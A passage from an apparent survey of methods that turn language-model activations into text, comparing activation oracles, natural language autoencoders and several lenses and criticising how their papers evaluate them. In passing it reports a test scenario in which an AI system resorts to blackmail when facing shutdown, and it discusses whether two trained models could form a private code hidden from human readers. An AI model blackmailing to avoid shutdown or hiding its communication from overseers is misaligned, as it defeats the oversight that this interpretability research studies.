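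In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) developed much the same idea at the same time. They wrote a prompt asking a chat model to summarise a message, with five placeholder tokens in place of the message, and replaced all five with the activation they wanted to read. In LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, they always made the replacement at layer 3, whichever layer the activation came from. Like nostalgebraist, they expected activations from different layers to share a format. Belrose and colleagues measured representational drift, which is a reason to doubt this for activations from late layers.

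SelfIE has a built-in check for one kind of invention. If the model writes "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may have contained only Mount Everest, and the rest may be what usually follows those words. For each word $t_i$ of the description, Chen and colleagues compare its probability with and without the activation:

$$\text{relevancy}(t_i) = P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i})$$

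where $I$ is the prompt that asks for a summary and $t_{<i}$ are the words written so far. "Tourist attraction" should score low. The score can miss things in the other direction, though. "Everest" often follows "Mount" anyway, so it might get a probability of 0.6 with the activation and 0.5 without it. Its score would be only 0.1 even if the activation was entirely about Everest.

Neither method trains the model to read activations. Its training rewarded only text that people would write or like, so it produces such text when it can't interpret an activation. Barez and colleagues describe the underlying problem as unfamiliar input, since in ordinary use the start of the network never receives an activation from the middle.

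### Training on questions and answers

LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, deals with this by fine-tuning the verbalizer. Its training data consist of activations, questions about them, and answers. To get these, a proprietary language model writes a control prompt, for example an instruction to talk like a pirate, along with questions and answers about the behaviour it should cause. The model under study processes a conversation with that instruction, and the researchers save its activations. The verbalizer then learns to give the written answer $a$ to the question $q$ from the activation $h$, by minimising

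$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(h,q,a)}\big[\log p_\theta(a \mid h, q)\big]$$

The answer comes from a model that read the control prompt, and nobody checks that the activation contains that answer. When it doesn't, the verbalizer can still lower its loss by learning which answers usually go with which questions. The answers are also often vague. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reproduces a training example in which the question is how the assistant engages the user. The answer is that it presents logical paradoxes about quantum mechanics, "sparking curiosity and deeper inquiry". Only the part about paradoxes and quantum mechanics requires knowledge of the activation.

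In December 2025, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, broadened the training. An activation oracle is a LatentQA verbalizer that is meant to answer any question about any activation. They trained theirs on about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about system prompts, taken from the LatentQA data;
- seven classification tasks rewritten as yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive;
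- context prediction, in which the oracle receives activations from up to 20 neighbouring tokens and has to write up to 20 of the tokens that came just before or just after them.

Context prediction needs no labels, so any text can supply more of it.

The oracle's prompt gives the layer number, one "?" for each activation, and then the question. After the second layer, Karvonen and colleagues add each activation $v$ to the vector $h$ at its question mark, rescaled to the same length:

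$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Activation Oracles adds a rescaled $v$ to the existing activation because replacing the activation, as LatentQA does, made activations grow excessively during training. The rescaling lets one oracle read activations from different layers, and even differences between two models' activations, without adjustment. The oracle can't use an activation's length, since doubling $v$ leaves the rescaled vector unchanged. Training took 10 hours on one H100 graphics processor for Qwen3-8B and 90 hours on an H200 for Llama-3.3-70B.

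All three kinds of training example have an answer, so the oracle never learns to decline to answer. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that it often guesses wrong and doesn't indicate when it is unsure. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, had four oracles rate their confidence numerically, but the ratings were uninformative for all four. Sampling twenty answers and counting how many agreed worked better, as did having the oracle score each possible answer when these could be listed in advance.

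The question itself can also lead an oracle to make things up, because it indicates what sort of answer is expected and so makes a plausible guess easy to produce. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles with a simpler recipe and found that rewording a question could raise or lower scores by ten percentage points. When they asked one oracle why a model had answered as it did about bypassing electronic locks, it made up a story about memorable brand names.

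Context prediction also directly rewards text inversion, because the task is to write the previous tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained models to write out the text before an activation, using up to three million sequences, and then fine-tuned them on questions. In one test, the models trained on the most sequences ignored the question and tried to reproduce the preceding text. But text inversion can't explain everything oracles do. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles sometimes recovered a secret word that a model had learned during fine-tuning and that appeared nowhere in its input, even though the oracles hadn't been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. Earlier, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* had found that LatentQA performed close to chance on a similar test.

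### Rebuilding the activation from its description

Question-and-answer training needs cases where someone already knows what the activation should contain. The natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published in May 2026, does without them. One language model, the activation verbalizer, describes an activation $h$ in a text $z$. Another, the activation reconstructor, reads only that text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original:

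$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(h)}\Big[\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2\Big]$$

The idea is that a description from which one can rebuild the activation must have captured what was in it.

Both models start as copies of the model under study, and the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one where the activation came from. The reconstructor trains by ordinary regression. The verbalizer can't, because choosing words is not a smooth operation that one can differentiate. It trains by reinforcement learning, in which it writes several descriptions of the same activation and learns to favour those from which the reconstructor gets closest. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, write the reward in a form that is easy to read. If all activations have the same standard length, it is

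$$r = -2\,(1 - \cos(h, \hat{h}))$$

with $\hat{h}$ the rebuilt activation. The reward is 0 for the right direction and −2 for one at right angles to it.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or about 576 processor-hours, which is several times what an activation oracle for a model more than twice the size needed. Each description then takes about 500 tokens to write.

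Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first gave both models a warm start, because an untrained verbalizer wrote nonsense. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed the features that a language model would probably use to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to produce these lists from activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. This alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that the instructions to Claude lead "the witness" and introduce unknown biases. Claude saw the text but no activations, so at this stage the verbalizer was learning to write Claude's guesses about what was happening inside a language model. The verbalizer kept the format of Claude's lists through all the later training.

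The reward doesn't require descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the finished autoencoders for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Each change made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. The verbalizer could also just copy the input. It sometimes quotes sentences from it, but many training contexts were too long to fit in a description.

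The more serious problem is that the verbalizer makes false claims about the text. Given a text about Korean historical records, it wrote that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle that did not appear there. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. The reward helps to explain this, because the name of a wrong but related chronicle still points the reconstructor towards Korean history and so may well bring the rebuilt activation closer to the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions and found that, on average, removing true claims harmed the reconstruction most, followed by false claims related to the text, then unrelated false claims. The differences were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

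Only claims about the input text could be checked, because there is no ground truth for what the model was thinking. The Alignment Forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* therefore calls a description that presents a baking recipe as a text about dogs "implausible" rather than false, since the model may have been representing dogs.

The verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study, so it also has the same knowledge. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) lists this as a limitation of its own experiments, which can't separate information in the activation from information the verbalizer already had. The problem is worst with model organisms. In one audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started the autoencoder from the model organism itself, which had learned about a fictitious Oxford study. Some of the descriptions named the study, but that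 information could have come from the activation or from the verbalizer's own weights.

An autoencoder does have two advantages over an oracle. Nobody asks it anything, so its descriptions can't take their cue from a question. If it brings up Russian while reading an English conversation, that is better evidence than a "yes" to the question of whether the user is Russian. The reconstructor also makes it possible to test a description by intervention. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, along with related words, and rebuilt an activation from each version. They added the difference $\Delta$ to the model's real activation, scaled by a strength $\alpha$:

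$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" in roughly half of the samples, some of them not very coherent. This supports the claim that the model was planning its rhyme, but not the rest of the description, which contained lines of verse that were never in the prompt.

### Rebuilding it from a few phrases

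An appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a stricter relative of the autoencoder, the oracle lens. It builds on the template lens, which assigns a direction to each word in a fixed list. Gurnee and colleagues trained a reconstructor to predict such a direction for any phrase, and then froze it. After that they trained a second model, the oracle, to propose phrases $p_1, \dots, p_K$ whose directions add up to the activation as nearly as possible:

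$$h \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k\, r(p_k), \qquad c_k \ge 0$$

Here $r$ is the frozen reconstructor and the $c_k$ are nonnegative weights. In most of the paper's examples, the oracle proposes ten phrases of four tokens each.

In an autoencoder, both models train together, so the reconstructor can learn to use whatever the verbalizer tends to invent. The oracle lens's frozen reconstructor can't do this, and each phrase has to improve the reconstruction as one term in a simple sum. Gurnee and colleagues suspect for this reason that the oracle lens invents less, but they did not measure it. They report that on Claude Haiku 4.5, the phrases explained only 31% of the variance on average. They computed this after rescaling activations to vary equally in all directions, so it isn't directly comparable with the autoencoders' 0.6 to 0.8. With so much unexplained, a concept's absence from the ten phrases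 is weak evidence that the activation doesn't contain it.

The reward favours phrases that the model is about to write, because the templates come from passages that stop just before a given word. Within code, the oracle lens mostly gave the next piece of code. At full stops, line breaks and similar places, the phrases read more like comments on the situation. In the test scenario where an AI system resorts to blackmail, the oracle lens gave "This would be equivalent to my own deletion" at the timestamp of an email about shutting the system down. When Gurnee and colleagues let the model continue from that point, it wrote only the expected "2 hours ago". A readout should ideally find comments like this, but the wording comes from the oracle, and the use of the first person may too.

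Others can't check these examples directly because Anthropic has not released the Haiku oracle. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* therefore uses a public version for Qwen3.6-27B, and this version reads activations at one fixed layer.

### Rebuilding the text

All the trained verbalizers so far are tied to one model or its close relatives. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), or UAV, uses the same kind of describing model for many models under study, called donors. A small network called an adapter converts a donor's activation into soft tokens, vectors that take the place of word embeddings in the describing model's prompt. Each donor and each layer needs its own adapter.

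In the first stage of training, the adapter learns to convert an activation into soft tokens from which the frozen describing model can write out the text up to that position. In the second, the adapter and describing model train together on questions about the text, such as a person's profession or the gist of a passage. A new donor needs only a new adapter, and the describing model can stay unchanged. Using a describing model with 4 billion parameters instead of 12 billion reduced one pass through the question data from 26.5 to 11.6 processor-hours.

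The first stage of UAV's training is text inversion, or reconstructing text from hidden states, and the second rewards answers that could be inferred from the text alone. A verbalizer that reconstructed the text perfectly and read nothing else would therefore get the maximum score. The UAV paper acknowledges this limit by describing the method as a readout of recoverable information, not an explanation of what the model does. Using a different model to describe the donor's hidden states limits one source of confusion, because the describing model can't already know a secret that only the donor learned in fine-tuning. But Karvonen and colleagues cite evidence that models explain their own computations better than other models do.

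AVPO, which Zhao and colleagues published in September 2026, has the same adapter design as UAV and some of the same researchers. Its explicit purpose is text inversion. An inverter writes the text from the activation without seeing any question, and a separate, frozen model then answers questions from that text alone. When an answer is wrong, a person can read the text to see whether the inverter lost the information or the second model misread it, whereas an oracle produces no intermediate text to check.

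After ordinary training on reconstruction, the inverter writes eight versions of each text and learns to prefer the better ones. The score for a version $\hat{x}$ of the text $x$ is

$$R(x,\hat{x}) = \lambda_g G + \lambda_d D + \lambda_a A$$

$G$ measures whether another model can use $\hat{x}$ to answer a question about the gist of the original text, and $D$ does the same for a question about a detail. $A$ compares the names and numbers in the two texts using the F1 score, which combines the share of the original's names and numbers that appear in $\hat{x}$ with the share of those in $\hat{x}$ that are correct.

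$A$ is meant to discourage invented details, but it can still reward guessing. Suppose the original contains one name and one year. A version with the right name scores an F1 of 2/3 if it omits the year, 1/2 if it gets the year wrong, and 1 if it gets the year right. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever the guess has more than a one-in-three chance of being right, and the threshold is lower still if the detail question asks for the year. An inverter with broad world knowledge can often guess more accurately than that. Zhao and colleagues report that AVPO invents fewer details than oracles do. This may well be true, but a correct detail still doesn't show that the activation contained it. The rewards also led to repetition. After four rounds of this training on Llama-3.1-8B, more than a quarter of the inverter's texts consisted largely of repeated phrases, up from fewer than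 one in a hundred.

### Whether Patchscopes unified the field

The subtitle of *Patchscopes* calls it a unifying framework, and its notation covers a surprising range of earlier work. Ghandeharioun and colleagues use it to express the lenses and several causal interventions, such as replacing an activation with zeros, but not probes, which their table marks as not applicable. If later researchers had adopted the notation, readers could have compared their methods setting by setting.

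They mostly went their own way, down to the names of the two models involved:

| Work | Model under study | Model that writes the words |
|---|---|---|
| Ghandeharioun and colleagues | source model | target model |
| Karvonen and colleagues | target model | activation oracle |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | target model | activation verbalizer |
| *Universal Activation Verbalizer* | donor model | decoder |
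| Zhao and colleagues | donor model | inverter |
| *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* | monitored model | activation verbaliser |

*Patchscopes* uses "target prompt" for the text that receives the activation, while *Activation Oracles* uses it for the text that the activation comes from. Notation also differs. *Patchscopes* puts a star on the target layer and position, but Chen and colleagues, who were working at the same time, put it on the source layer and position.

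Patchscopes was meant to be a framework that covered rival methods, but the name caught on for something much narrower. Karvonen and colleagues use "PatchScopes" for an activation oracle without training. UAV and AVPO list it next to SelfIE as a training-free baseline, and Barez and colleagues say LatentQA solves a problem with "Patchscopes-style methods".

One likely reason is that the notation describes where an activation goes, while later verbalizers differ mainly in their training. An activation oracle and the verbalizer half of an autoencoder look much alike in the notation, because in both cases a modified copy of the model under study receives a rescaled activation near its input. The notation doesn't record the questions and answers used to train the oracle, or the reconstructor used to train the verbalizer. It is also designed for replacing one vector with one activation, whereas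 oracles take in many activations and add them instead of replacing vectors, and UAV turns one activation into dozens of soft tokens.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues might accept this verdict, because their appendix says that the notation is not in itself a contribution. They wanted it to reveal gaps and suggest new methods. The gaps they listed included moving activations between models of different families and inserting several activations at once. UAV has since moved activations between families, and activation oracles have inserted several at once, though the papers on both methods use other terms.

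## Comparisons in papers that introduce a method

Much of the evidence about which readout method works better comes from the people who invented the methods. A paper that introduces a method usually tests it against a few older ones, and its authors choose the baselines, the task and the metric.

The table below lists such tests for eight methods. It is only a sample and omits the papers that introduced Patchscopes, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders. The J-lens, the template lens and the oracle lens come from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026) introduced the R-lens in a forum post, *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*. Concept Lens, from *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, looks for concepts that take several tokens to write.

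| New method | Rivals | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned lens (2023) | logit lens | predicting the next token | perplexity, bias |
| J-lens (July 2026) | logit lens, tuned lens | finding and editing intermediate concepts; predicting the next token | pass@k, change in output, agreement with the model |
| Template lens (July 2026) | J-lens | finding and editing concepts of one to four tokens | share in the top ten, share of successful swaps |
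| Oracle lens (July 2026) | none | none | examples only |
| R-lens (August 2026) | J-lens, and the logit lens in one test | finding intermediate concepts | pass@10, accuracy lost after ablation |
| Concept Lens (August 2026) | template lens, oracle lens | finding and editing concepts of several tokens | share in the top ten, share of successful swaps |
| AVPO (September 2026) | Patchscopes, SelfIE, activation oracle, LatentQA, UAV | answering questions about the input text | grade from a language model |
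| iLens (November 2026) | logit lens, embedding lens, J-lens, Patchscopes | finding and editing concepts in text and images | pass@10, probability, depth |

These tests involve 15 methods. Only 32 of the 105 possible pairs were tested on the same task with the same metric. The papers on AVPO and iLens account for 25 of the 32, so most of these direct comparisons date from September 2026 or later. The only pairs that more than one paper tested are the logit lens with the tuned lens and the logit lens with the J-lens.

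Authors sometimes know about a similar method but don't compare theirs with it. Belrose and colleagues, who introduced the tuned lens, mention a fairly similar method that another group published at the same time, but leave the comparison to future work.

### How a change of target reverses a ranking

To compute pass@k, someone has to decide which word counts as correct. On a two-step prompt, it could be the intermediate concept or the answer. Suppose that lens A and lens B each read one activation from four prompts and give the following top three words. (The lists are fictional, but the prompts resemble ones that researchers have used.)

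| Prompt | Intermediate concept | Answer | Lens A | Lens B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colour of the planet fourth from the Sun is | Mars | red | Mars, planet, red | red, orange, Mars |
| The capital of the country where sushi originated is | Japan | Tokyo | Japan, Asia, city | Tokyo, Kyoto, the |
| The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is | spider | 8 | web, spider, legs | 8, 6, 4 |
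| Lo opuesto de "grande" es (the opposite of "big" is) | small | pequeño | small, opposite, big | pequeño, el, small |

Which lens does better depends on the target. Lens A ranks the intermediate concept first for three out of four prompts and never ranks the answer first, while lens B ranks the answer first for every prompt and never the intermediate concept.

| Target | Score | Lens A | Lens B |
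|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate concept | pass@1 | 75% | 0% |
| Intermediate concept | pass@3 | 100% | 50% |
| Answer | pass@1 | 0% | 100% |
| Answer | pass@3 | 25% | 100% |

The results also depend on k. Lens B looks useless for intermediate concepts at k = 1 but finds half of them at k = 3, because it ranks them below its forecasts.

Gurnee and colleagues found this reversal with real lenses. They assembled six sets of prompts: two-step questions, short passages that evoke an unnamed idea, questions in other languages, arithmetic with several operations, rhyming couplets and misspelled words. For each prompt, they knew which concept the model should work out and chose one token position where they looked for it. They accepted a success at any layer and computed pass@k for a range of values of k. They then took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept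 first scores 1. They plotted k on a logarithmic scale, so going from 1 to 10 counts as much as going from 10 to 100.

The J-lens scored highest on all six sets and the tuned lens lowest. The J-lens's lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step questions and evocative passages, and substantial for the other four sets. The tuned lens found almost nothing in the passages and couplets. At the positions tested there, the next token was a full stop or a line break, so a lens that forecasts the next token would list little else.

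The order was reversed when the lenses were scored on matching the model's own next-token predictions. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the J-lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a strength, since they did not design the J-lens to forecast. That is fair, but the same defence applies to the tuned lens on the test of intermediate concepts. They picked prompts where the intermediate concept differs from the output, so a lens that predicted the output perfectly would get no credit for doing so.

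The logit lens did better than its early-layer scores suggest. On the Mars prompt, it listed "Mars" and "red" at about the same upper layers as the J-lens, but below 58% of the network's depth it gave only fragments such as "vah". More generally, the two lenses disagreed most between about 38% and 58% of the depth, and their lists converged after that. This may explain the J-lens's small lead on two-step questions, since a score that accepts any layer gives full credit for a concept that appears late.

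A lens can list the right word even if its direction for that word isn't the one the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ablated each lens's direction for the intermediate concept, meaning they removed the part of the activation that lay along it, and measured how much the model's output changed. On two-step questions, ablating the J-lens directions changed the output about twice as much, in KL divergence, as ablating those from either other lens. A larger change could just mean that the ablation did more general damage. Their swap test is more specific because it counts only cases where the model gives the answer that fits the new concept. The J-lens directions also worked substantially more often on this test in all three Claude models.

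The version of the J-lens used for Sonnet 4.5 recovered concepts slightly better than the other versions tested on these prompts. Picking a version by its test score gives a method an advantage its rivals don't have, but these versions scored so similarly that the choice can't explain much of the J-lens's lead.

### New lenses against their predecessors

The tuned lens did well on its inventors' test for the same reason it did badly on this one. Belrose and colleagues scored it on perplexity, which is lower when a predictor anticipates the next token better. On 16.4 million held-out tokens per model, the tuned lens consistently had much lower perplexity than the logit lens. On BLOOM 560M, they also tested both lenses with and without nostalgebraist's repair, which runs the model's last layer, and the tuned lens was better both ways. These results are solid evidence about forecasting, but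 Belrose and colleagues did not score intermediate concepts.

The template lens extends the J-lens to whole words. Gurnee and colleagues compared the two on 126 two-step prompts with intermediate concepts of one to four tokens. The J-lens's success rate fell sharply as the concepts got longer, while the template lens's stayed about the same. They found the same pattern when they swapped concepts in 112 pairs.

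The results were less clear for one-token concepts, which both lenses can handle. On these new prompts, the template lens was slightly worse at reading concepts and somewhat better at swapping them. On the 50 two-step prompts from the original test, it was somewhat better at reading and worse at swapping. With 50 prompts, a success rate near 70% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so neither result is good evidence of a difference.

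Blank and colleagues compared the R-lens with the J-lens on five sets of prompts much like those of Gurnee and colleagues, but averaged pass@10 over layers instead of accepting a success at any layer. This choice alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model has 40 layers. Lens C has the right word in its top ten at 10 of the layers for every prompt, while lens D has it at 30 of the layers for half of the prompts and at none for the rest. If a success at any layer counts, C scores 100% and D scores 50%. Averaged over layers, C scores 25% and D scores 37.5%.

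The R-lens had a better average than the J-lens on every model except the smallest ordinary model and the smallest mixture-of-experts model (a type that uses only some of its feed-forward parts for each token). Its lead grew with model size. At the word "sushi" in the prompt about sushi, "Japan" appeared in the R-lens's list at layer 2 and in the J-lens's at layer 14. Blank and colleagues say that most concepts reach the J-lens's list eventually, so the R-lens is more useful for finding out when a concept appears than whether it does. The R-lens's lead would probably be smaller on a score that accepts any layer.

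"Japan" at layer 2 might also be an association with sushi that plays no part in finding the capital. Blank and colleagues partly addressed this with an ablation test on 30 two-step questions. They sampled eight answers to each question before and after removing a lens's direction for the intermediate concept. On nearly all models, accuracy fell much more when they removed the R-lens directions than when they removed the J-lens or logit-lens directions. This held even when they changed only the first half of the layers, except on the two smaller mixture-of-experts models.

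### Five readouts on open models

Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared iLens with four other readouts on 18 language models. Their five text tasks came from Gurnee and colleagues' work: misspellings, questions in other languages, two-step questions, arithmetic, and a dual task in which the model handles two things at once. They also averaged pass@10 over layers. For five of the models, the averages over the five tasks were as follows, in per cent:

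| Model | Logit lens | Embedding lens | J-lens | Patchscopes | iLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.2 | 19.0 | 23.2 | 23.9 | **25.9** |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.6 | 14.2 | 20.9 | 21.8 | **29.4** |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.8 | 6.8 | 9.4 | **22.9** | 19.7 |
| Gemma3-12B | 23.0 | 0.3 | 18.5 | 19.5 | **27.9** |
| OLMo3-7B | 16.3 | 22.2 | 19.2 | 19.4 | **28.2** |

iLens had the highest average on four of the five. It also tended to find concepts earlier. On Qwen3.5-9B, the right word first entered its top ten at 50% of the depth on average, compared with 64% for the logit lens, if words that never appeared count as 100%.

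iLens's lead is much less consistent task by task. Across the 25 combinations of model and task, iLens had the highest pass@10 in nine, Patchscopes in seven, the embedding lens in four, the logit lens in three and the J-lens in two. On Qwen3.5-9B, iLens came first only on two-step questions. The embedding lens scored 82% on misspellings for that model, against 16% for iLens, but it scored 0% on arithmetic. That pattern makes sense for a lens that uses the input vocabulary, because to read a misspelled word the model presumably has to work out which word the writer meant.

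Patchscopes' high averages come largely from arithmetic, on which it scored 62% with all three Qwen models. The other methods' arithmetic scores varied a lot across these models. On all three, the right number first appeared at about 40% of the depth on average, and a score of 62% means that it then stayed in the top ten at nearly every later layer. Patchscopes may be good at reading numbers, or it may list digits whatever the activation. There are only ten digits, so if most of the correct results are single digits, a list of only digits would nearly always succeed. Running the method on activations from unrelated prompts would show which explanation is right.

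Perhaps the most surprising result is that the logit lens, an older method, had a higher average than the J-lens on three of the five models, although the J-lens had won on every set of prompts in its inventors' test. The J-lens still beat the logit lens on two-step questions with all five models, and scored more than twice as high on three of them. It lost on arithmetic with four models and on misspellings with three, although its lead on both tasks had been substantial on Claude. Averaging over layers, the different models, or the text that Banayeeanzade and colleagues used to fit the J-lens could have contributed to these differences from the inventors' test.

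Banayeeanzade and colleagues left out the tuned lens for two reasons. It is trained to predict the model's output, so it may miss intermediate concepts, and Gurnee and colleagues had already found it worse than the logit lens and the J-lens at recovering them. The first reason is good. The second is weaker because it relies on a ranking from one paper and one company's models, and part of that ranking, the J-lens's lead over the logit lens, did not hold in Banayeeanzade and colleagues' own test. Fitting a tuned lens to 18 models takes some effort, but including it for two or three would have shown whether the rest of the ranking held.

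iLens did best on images. The tasks were to find the shape, colour, identity or other attributes of an object, or its relation to another object, in the activations for the matching part of a picture. On Qwen3-VL-8B, iLens's average pass@10 was 55%, compared with 25% for Patchscopes, 21% for the logit lens and 13% for the J-lens. On Qwen3.5-9B, which also takes in images, Patchscopes came much closer, with 57% to iLens's 61%.

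For interventions, Banayeeanzade and colleagues measured how far an edit raised the new word in the model's output and lowered the old one. They also ran a useful control, the J-lens with iLens's editing rule in place of its own swap. On Qwen3.5-9B, the J-lens scored 4.7 with its own swap and 10.2 with iLens's rule, while iLens scored 27.9, so the rule accounts for some of iLens's advantage but not most of it. On Gemma3-12B, iLens's rule lowered the J-lens's score from 1.7 to 0.7.

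This score is easier to satisfy than Gurnee and colleagues' swap test, which required an answer that follows from the new concept, such as "6" for "ant". Because this score rewards the new word itself, it can't distinguish a model that reasons with the concept from one that an edit has pushed into saying the word. iLens's rule computes its edit from the gradient of the new word's log-odds at the output, which is close to what this score measures.

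### Verbalizers with the same training data

Zhao and colleagues compared AVPO with five other verbalizers. For each text, which had at most 64 tokens, they gave each method only the last token's activation and asked one question about the gist and one about a detail. The 1,560 test texts came from six kinds of source, including Wikipedia, news stories and messages to chatbots. They retrained activation oracles, LatentQA and UAV on the same texts they used for AVPO, and chose layers using separate validation texts. The language model Qwen3-32B graded every answer from 0 to 4, and they rescaled the grades to run from 0 to 1.

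| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-Small-24B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes (adapted) | 0.027 | 0.017 |
| SelfIE (adapted) | 0.120 | 0.044 |
| Activation oracle | 0.423 | 0.496 |
| LatentQA | 0.475 | 0.516 |
| UAV | 0.492 | 0.433 |
| AVPO before preference training | 0.458 | 0.473 |
| AVPO | 0.608 | 0.587 |

On the Mistral model, UAV used a describing model with only 4 billion parameters. AVPO scored 0.638 with that same describing model, so the model's size doesn't explain UAV's low score there.

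The scores for Patchscopes and SelfIE are weak evidence of how well either method works as its inventors used it. Zhao and colleagues put the test question directly to a model that had no training in reading activations. They dropped the worked examples in the original Patchscopes prompts and SelfIE's request for a summary, and they describe their version of Patchscopes as a controlled adaptation, not an exact reproduction.

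The original activation oracle differed from LatentQA mainly in its broader training, but this test removed that difference by training both methods on the same 331,520 questions and answers. The remaining difference is mostly in how they insert the activation, though their learning rates also differ. LatentQA's lead of 0.052 on Llama is therefore a result about insertion and doesn't show that its original training was better than the oracle's.

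AVPO's lead comes from a stage of training that used the test's judge, Qwen3-32B. After ordinary training on reconstruction, AVPO scored 0.458 on Llama, below both LatentQA and UAV. In the preference training that followed, Qwen3-32B supplied most of the reward, using the same prompts it later used to grade the test. AVPO's score rose to 0.511 after one round and 0.608 after four. None of the competing methods was trained on the judge's grades. Qwen3-32B also answered the questions for AVPO from the reconstructed text, whereas the other verbalizers had to answer themselves. Some of AVPO's advantage may therefore come from the reading ability of a much larger model.

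Zhao and colleagues checked the judge against four others and found that its grades correlated at about 0.88 with those of GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.3-70B. This agreement is reassuring for ordinary answers, but less so for a method trained on one judge's grades, because the method may learn to produce whatever that particular judge overrates.

A second test avoids part of this problem, since GPT-4.1-mini graded the open-ended answers and fixed rules checked the rest. It used 250 harmful requests and 250 one-sentence summaries of fictional patients, all unlike the training data. With this different judge, AVPO still led on gist, scoring 0.77 on what the harmful requests were asking for, while the next best method, UAV, scored 0.66.

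AVPO often did worse than competing methods on facts about patients. It gave the right sex for 70% of patients, the same share that the answering model got right with no text, while the competing methods got 99% or more. It gave the right name for only 3%, compared with 9% for LatentQA. But AVPO gave an invented name for 10% of patients, while the three retrained competing methods did so for 87% to 99%. Which method is better at names depends on how much worse a false name is than no name.

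Better text inversion raises all these scores, so they can't show which verbalizer best reveals information a model has computed itself. Zhao and colleagues discuss natural language autoencoders but do not test them.

### Concepts of several tokens

Concept Lens tries to recover phrases such as "black hole" from a lens's list of single tokens. It takes promising tokens from the list, such as "black", and has the model complete each one with the original prompt in context. It then derives a direction for each completed phrase and scores that direction against the activation.

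*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* compares Concept Lens with the template lens on 2,400 two-step prompts and five models. Averaged over the models, Concept Lens ranked the correct concept in the top ten at some middle layer for 36.6% of prompts when it used the J-lens and 54.5% when it used the R-lens. The template lens did so for 21.7%, but its fixed list contained only 25.7% of the correct concepts, even after the researchers tripled its standard length.

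They also repeated the test with the correct concept added to every method's candidates. The template lens then succeeded on 74% of prompts on average, and Concept Lens with the J-lens on 89%. On the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, the two were almost level, at 81% and 83%. The template lens's main weakness in this test was therefore its vocabulary.

Concept Lens also had information that the template lens lacked, because it uses the prompt to generate candidates. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the concept correctly 89.9% of the time, so the concept can often be guessed from clues in the text. The researchers found that ranking the candidates by their match with the activation worked better than ranking them by how likely the model was to write them. The text alone is therefore unlikely to explain the results, but Concept Lens still has an advantage over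 a method that never uses the prompt.

The gap was wider for concept swaps. Concept Lens brought the new answer into the model's top ten and pushed the old one out in 16% to 59% of trials, depending on the model and the underlying lens. The template lens did so in 1% to 10%. In the paper that introduced the template lens, its swaps worked about as well as the J-lens's for single-token concepts and better for longer ones. The two papers used different models, prompts and ways of making the swap, so it is hard to tell whether the template lens is fragile or just did badly in this procedure.

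The comparison with the oracle lens was much narrower, because the public version reads only one layer of Qwen3.6-27B. For each of the 2,400 prompts, all the methods read the same activation and produced up to ten phrases.

| Method | Correct concept appears within a phrase | A phrase is exactly the correct concept |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with J-lens | 1.08% | 1.08% |
| Concept Lens with R-lens | 2.79% | 2.79% |
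| Oracle lens | 2.17% | 0.38% |

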